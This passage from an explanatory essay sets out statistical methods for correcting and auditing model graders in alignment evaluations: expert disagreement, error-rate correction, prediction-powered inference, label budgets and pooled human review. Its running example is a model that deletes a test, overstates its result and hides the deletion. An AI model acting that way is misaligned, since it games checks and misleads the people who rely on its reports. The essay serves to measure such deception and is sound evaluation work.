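Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines the intervals of several graders by taking a weighted average of their endpoints. The average alone has no guarantee, so the method uses another set of human scores to adjust the combined interval. The team must fix the weights before this adjustment. If the graders share mistakes, the adjusted interval will tend to be wider.

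### When experts divide 60 to 40

All of these methods compare a grader's confidence with human labels. But what should that confidence be when people disagree, for example if 60% of experts would call the report on the deleted test deceptive and 40% would not?

*Trust or Escalate* takes the label most experts would choose as its target. If that label is correct, a grader that knows the experts' views should be almost certain of "deceptive". But in practice a team sees only a small panel. Three randomly chosen experts would have a majority for "deceptive" only 65% of the time, so a grader with a justified confidence of 1 would look badly overconfident.

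The other option is to predict which label a randomly chosen expert would give, and then the right confidence is 0.6. The expected Brier score for a confidence of c in "deceptive" is 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c², which is lowest at c = 0.6. This target is close to Maron and Kuhns's original idea, where a weight of 0.6 means that 60% of interested readers would use the term. The team also needs only one label per transcript if it chooses the expert at random and labels many transcripts.

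For most alignment evaluations, the second target seems better because it preserves disagreement that a majority label would hide. But a confidence of 0.6 can then mean either that the grader has good reason to expect experts to split 60 to 40, or that it missed something in the transcript that would lead nearly all of them to the same label. A stronger grader or a careful reader can help only if the grader missed something.

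Selective grading sends both kinds of item to the same reviewer. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per item and found that people disagreed more on the items that the graders had declined to label. An average of 82% of people chose the majority label on those items, compared with 90% on the rest. A team can estimate how often people disagree on declined items by having several people independently label a sample of them.

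## Whether a small set of human labels can correct a grader's results

Selective grading uses human labels to decide which of a grader's labels to accept. Human labels can also correct the grader's totals without identifying which individual labels are wrong. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how often a model deceives its users.

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

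Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts as deceptive. It flags 80% of deceptive transcripts, which is its sensitivity, and leaves 95% of honest ones unflagged, which is its specificity. This statistical meaning of "specificity" has nothing to do with the indexing term, which describes how narrow a label is. The corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

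= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

As a check, if 933 transcripts are deceptive and 9,067 are honest, the grader flags about 747 of the deceptive ones and 453 of the honest ones, for a total of 1,200, or 12% of all transcripts.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and tests it on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1 mini's raw verdicts gave the wrong win rate for all six models in the study, and the correction brought the average error close to zero.

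In practice, a team has to estimate the two error rates from human labels, and small mistakes in them matter. If the grader wrongly flags five of 100 honest transcripts, the specificity estimate is 0.95. If it had happened to flag three, the corrected rate would be 11.7%, and if it had flagged seven, 6.8%. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

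Here p is the flagged rate among n transcripts and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ human-labeled honest transcripts, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ human-labeled deceptive ones. The 95% interval in the example runs from about 4% to 15% with 100 transcripts of each kind, and from zero to about 21% with 20 of each.

Grading more transcripts would hardly narrow these intervals, because with 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts labelled, 94% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling more honest transcripts would help more. Lee and colleagues' rule would split 200 labels into about 157 honest transcripts and 43 deceptive ones, reducing the margin of error from 5.3 points to 4.5. But people have to read transcripts to know which are deceptive, so the team can only choose the split if it has an older labelled collection or plants the deception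 itself.

If the team ignored the grader and had people label 200 random transcripts, the margin would be 4.0 points, which is narrower than the margin of the corrected estimate. Similarly, Lee and colleagues examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to beat human labelling when half the items are positive. It needs about 96% when only 5% are positive, which is a high standard for an evaluation of rare faults.

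### When the error rates differ between models

Using error rates estimated on one model to correct another model's results can make a comparison between them less accurate. Suppose a second model also deceives in 9.3% of transcripts, but the grader wrongly flags 8% of its honest transcripts instead of 5%. The grader will flag 14.7% of this model's transcripts, and correcting with the old error rates will change that to 13.0%. The correction therefore increases the false difference between two equally honest models from 2.7 points to 3.6.

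The increase comes from dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. The correction makes a mismatch a third larger when J is 0.75 and five times as large when J is 0.2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with biology questions from an exam benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw results when Mistral Large was the grader. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09), but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

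Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. This would have exposed the problem in the biology test. But on mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal. Collecting human labels for every model in the comparison is therefore safer.

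### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It works as follows:

1. The grader labels all 10,000 transcripts and flags 12%.
2. People label a random sample of 200 and find 20 deceptive transcripts, or 10%.
3. The team looks up the grader's labels for the same 200 and finds that it flagged 26, or 13%.
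4. The grader's rate in the sample was three points too high, so the team subtracts three points from 12% and gets 9%.

The same calculation can start from the human labels. People found 10% in the sample, but the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of suspicious transcripts than the full set (the grader flagged 13% of the sample and 12% of the full set), so the estimate falls by one percentage point to 9%. Here the grader's results correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set.

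When the grader is poor, this adjustment is mostly noise, and the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023). Their version, *PPI++*, multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on the grader's quality and is close to zero for a useless grader. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate above would be 9.5%.

Here are the approximate margins for the running example, with a true rate of 9.3% and human labels for the same 200 random transcripts:

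| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than error-rate correction unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with error-rate correction. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The graders were weak on this task, so adding their judgments did not narrow the interval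 even with the best method.

Lee and colleagues prefer error-rate correction for a different reason. Suppose the human labels come from an older model that deceived in 20% of transcripts. The grader in the example would also have flagged 20% of those, because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel at that rate. Prediction-powered inference would have no error to subtract and would leave the new model's rate at 12%, while error-rate correction would correctly give 9.3%. Error-rate correction can therefore reuse old labels if the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but a new model may well change them. Prediction-powered inference doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires new labels for each model.

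Fresh labels do not correct a very poor grader's results either. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### How many labels, and which ones

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected result is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

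Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and people's. In the running example ρ² is 0.45, so 200 human labels combined with the grader's are as informative as about 358 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using. The gain may be smaller when grading the newest models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites a result that when the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades, such methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

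Graders that agree closely with people can still need correction. Arawjo simulated biased graders scoring groups that had no real difference. On rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when weighted kappa with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which many papers would call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because a small, steady bias is more likely to look like a real difference when there is little random noise. With yes-or-no labels, the false-positive rate could be about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81, although the test was supposed to allow only 5%. The exact figures depend on the biases Arawjo built into the simulations.

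Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison. Thirty is far too few for rare faults. If 2% of transcripts are deceptive, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none.

The labels used in the correction must also not have been used to improve the grader. A team that rewrites its prompt after looking at the grader's mistakes on the 200 transcripts will underestimate how often the grader makes mistakes on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states the general condition that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the inference. The easiest way to meet this condition is to set aside some human labels for improving the prompt and never use them in the correction.

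### Estimating graders and models together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate the graders' habits and the models' quality in a single regression. They explain the method with simulated data from an imaginary researcher called Florence. In one example, two models answer four questions 25 times each, and human and model graders score all 200 answers from 1 to 10. The regression gives each answer an underlying score:

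underlying score = average + grader effect + model effect + question effect + grader–question effect

Estimated cut-off points then turn this value into a score from 1 to 10. The grader effect measures how generous each grader is, and the grader–question effect shows whether a grader is unusually strict on a particular question.

Krippendorff's alpha for Florence's graders is below zero, but that alone is not a reason to discard the scores. Most of the disagreement was a constant difference in strictness, which would not change which of the two models ranked higher. In the regression, people consistently gave higher scores than the model graders, and the grader–question effects were close to zero. When Florence removes the estimated grader effects and simulates the scores again, alpha rises substantially.

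Because the data are simulated, the example shows that the method can find such a pattern, not that real graders behave this way. The regression also doesn't show whether the people were too generous or the model graders too strict, so Florence has to decide whose scale is right. Adding a term for each combination of grader and model can reveal a grader that favours its own model, but without human scores for both models it would be hard to say how much of the higher score was deserved.

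### The audit that Golub and colleagues propose

All of these methods depend on good human labels. Golub and colleagues recommend a way for a library to collect them when it tests automatic indexing. The library picks three subject areas that its collection covers well and draws 20 documents at random from each. Two professional indexers, two subject experts and two end users without expert knowledge each assign terms to every document, as does every program under test. The library then merges all the terms for each document into one list. Two senior indexers, preferably with two end users, remove the wrong terms and add any that everyone missed.

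The mix of people matters because each group tends to notice different things. An expert may recognise a method that the indexer overlooked, and an end user may think of a practical use for the document. With the merged list, a program also gets credit for good terms that no human indexer assigned.

Golub and colleagues know of no study of how many documents or indexers such an audit needs, and they say the numbers are a matter of judgment. They do expect that with fewer than 20 documents per subject, chance would affect the results too much. They also describe a version that saves a lot of work by having reviewers look only at the terms on which the program and an existing gold standard differ. This version assumes that the shared terms are right, which is risky for model graders because they often make the same mistakes as each other and sometimes the same mistakes as people.

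### An audit for a model grader

The same design works for a grader that lists faults in transcripts, with some changes.

1. **Fix the number of faults to report.** People and graders should follow one rule, such as "list every fault that would make a user trust the result less, up to five, with the most serious first". Otherwise a person who lists two faults and a grader that lists ten will disagree because of exhaustivity alone.
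2. **Choose the transcripts.** The team could draw 20 at random from each of three kinds of task, such as coding, research and customer service. These 60 are enough to expose a confusing rubric, but if 2% of transcripts are deceptive, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 are. The team should therefore add transcripts that are more likely to contain rare faults, and record how it chose them.
3. **Grade blind.** Two people trained on the rubric, two experts in the task and two ordinary users grade each transcript without seeing the model's name or anyone else's labels. A few weeks later, they regrade some of the transcripts without seeing their earlier labels. The team also reruns the grader on these, so that it can compare the consistency of both.
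4. **Pool and review the labels.** The team merges all the labels for a transcript, hides who or what gave them and shuffles the order. Senior reviewers read the transcript, accept or reject each label, and add any faults that are missing.

In the case of the deleted test, the grader might report "deleted a test" and "overstated the result", while a person might report "deleted a test" and "did not disclose the deletion". If the reviewers accept all three labels, the grader and the person each found two of the three faults. If the person's list were the gold standard instead, the grader would lose credit for correctly reporting "overstated the result".

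A team that oversamples rare faults must account for this when calculating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the team reviews 100 transcripts that the grader flagged and 100 that it did not. With the grader from the earlier example, reviewers would find about 62 deceptive transcripts in the flagged group and two in the other. If the team calculated directly from these 200 transcripts, sensitivity would be 62/64, or 97%, and specificity 98/136, or 72%. Both are badly wrong, because flagged transcripts make up half the sample but only 12% of the full set. With these values, the error-rate formula would give a negative rate of deception.

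The correct calculation weights each group by its real share:

0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 9%

Oversampling done this way lowers the margin of error to about 2.8 points, compared with 4.0 when people label 200 random transcripts and 3.0 with PPI++. The team still has to select transcripts at random within each group, and should decide in advance how many to take from each. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a fixed sampling plan. If reviewers choose what to read next based on what they have just found, the usual confidence intervals may be wrong.

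### When the human labels are inconsistent

These corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree with each other and with their own earlier labels. Golub and colleagues describe a study in which 40 people assessed the subject classes that a program had assigned to web pages. Despite detailed instructions, different people called the same class correct, partly correct and incorrect.

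Human mistakes inflate the measured rate of a rare fault, just as a grader's do. If 2% of transcripts are deceptive and people mislabel 5% of both deceptive and honest ones, they will label 6.8% of transcripts deceptive. Any correction based on these labels will move the estimate toward 6.8%, and collecting more of them will only make the team more confident in a figure over three times the true rate. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have an agreed procedure for settling disagreements, and Arawjo recommends mixing human and model labels only if people agree well with each other.

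Pooled review helps with some of this. If one person overlooks the deleted test but another reports it, the reviewers will see it. They can also check the transcript and reject false alarms, which should lower the 6.8% considerably. Because they see conflicting labels side by side, they can often tell whether someone missed a fact or interpreted the rule differently.

A pooled list of labels can't help with a fault that every person and every grader missed, unless the reviewers find it themselves. Reviewers may also accept a plausible label too easily once they see it, much as indexers may leave a program's suggested terms in place, so they should read the transcript and write down their own labels before they see the list. A fixed list would also penalise a later grader for finding something real that nobody had listed, as with the answer keys for search systems. Reviewers therefore need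 to examine any new labels before the team scores a new grader.

Human review can't establish a single correct label when the rubric allows two. If one reviewer thinks a literally true report is deceptive and the other does not, making them agree would only hide the rubric's ambiguity. The team can instead calculate the corrected rate twice, once counting only the transcripts that both reviewers call deceptive and once counting those that at least one does, and publish both figures.
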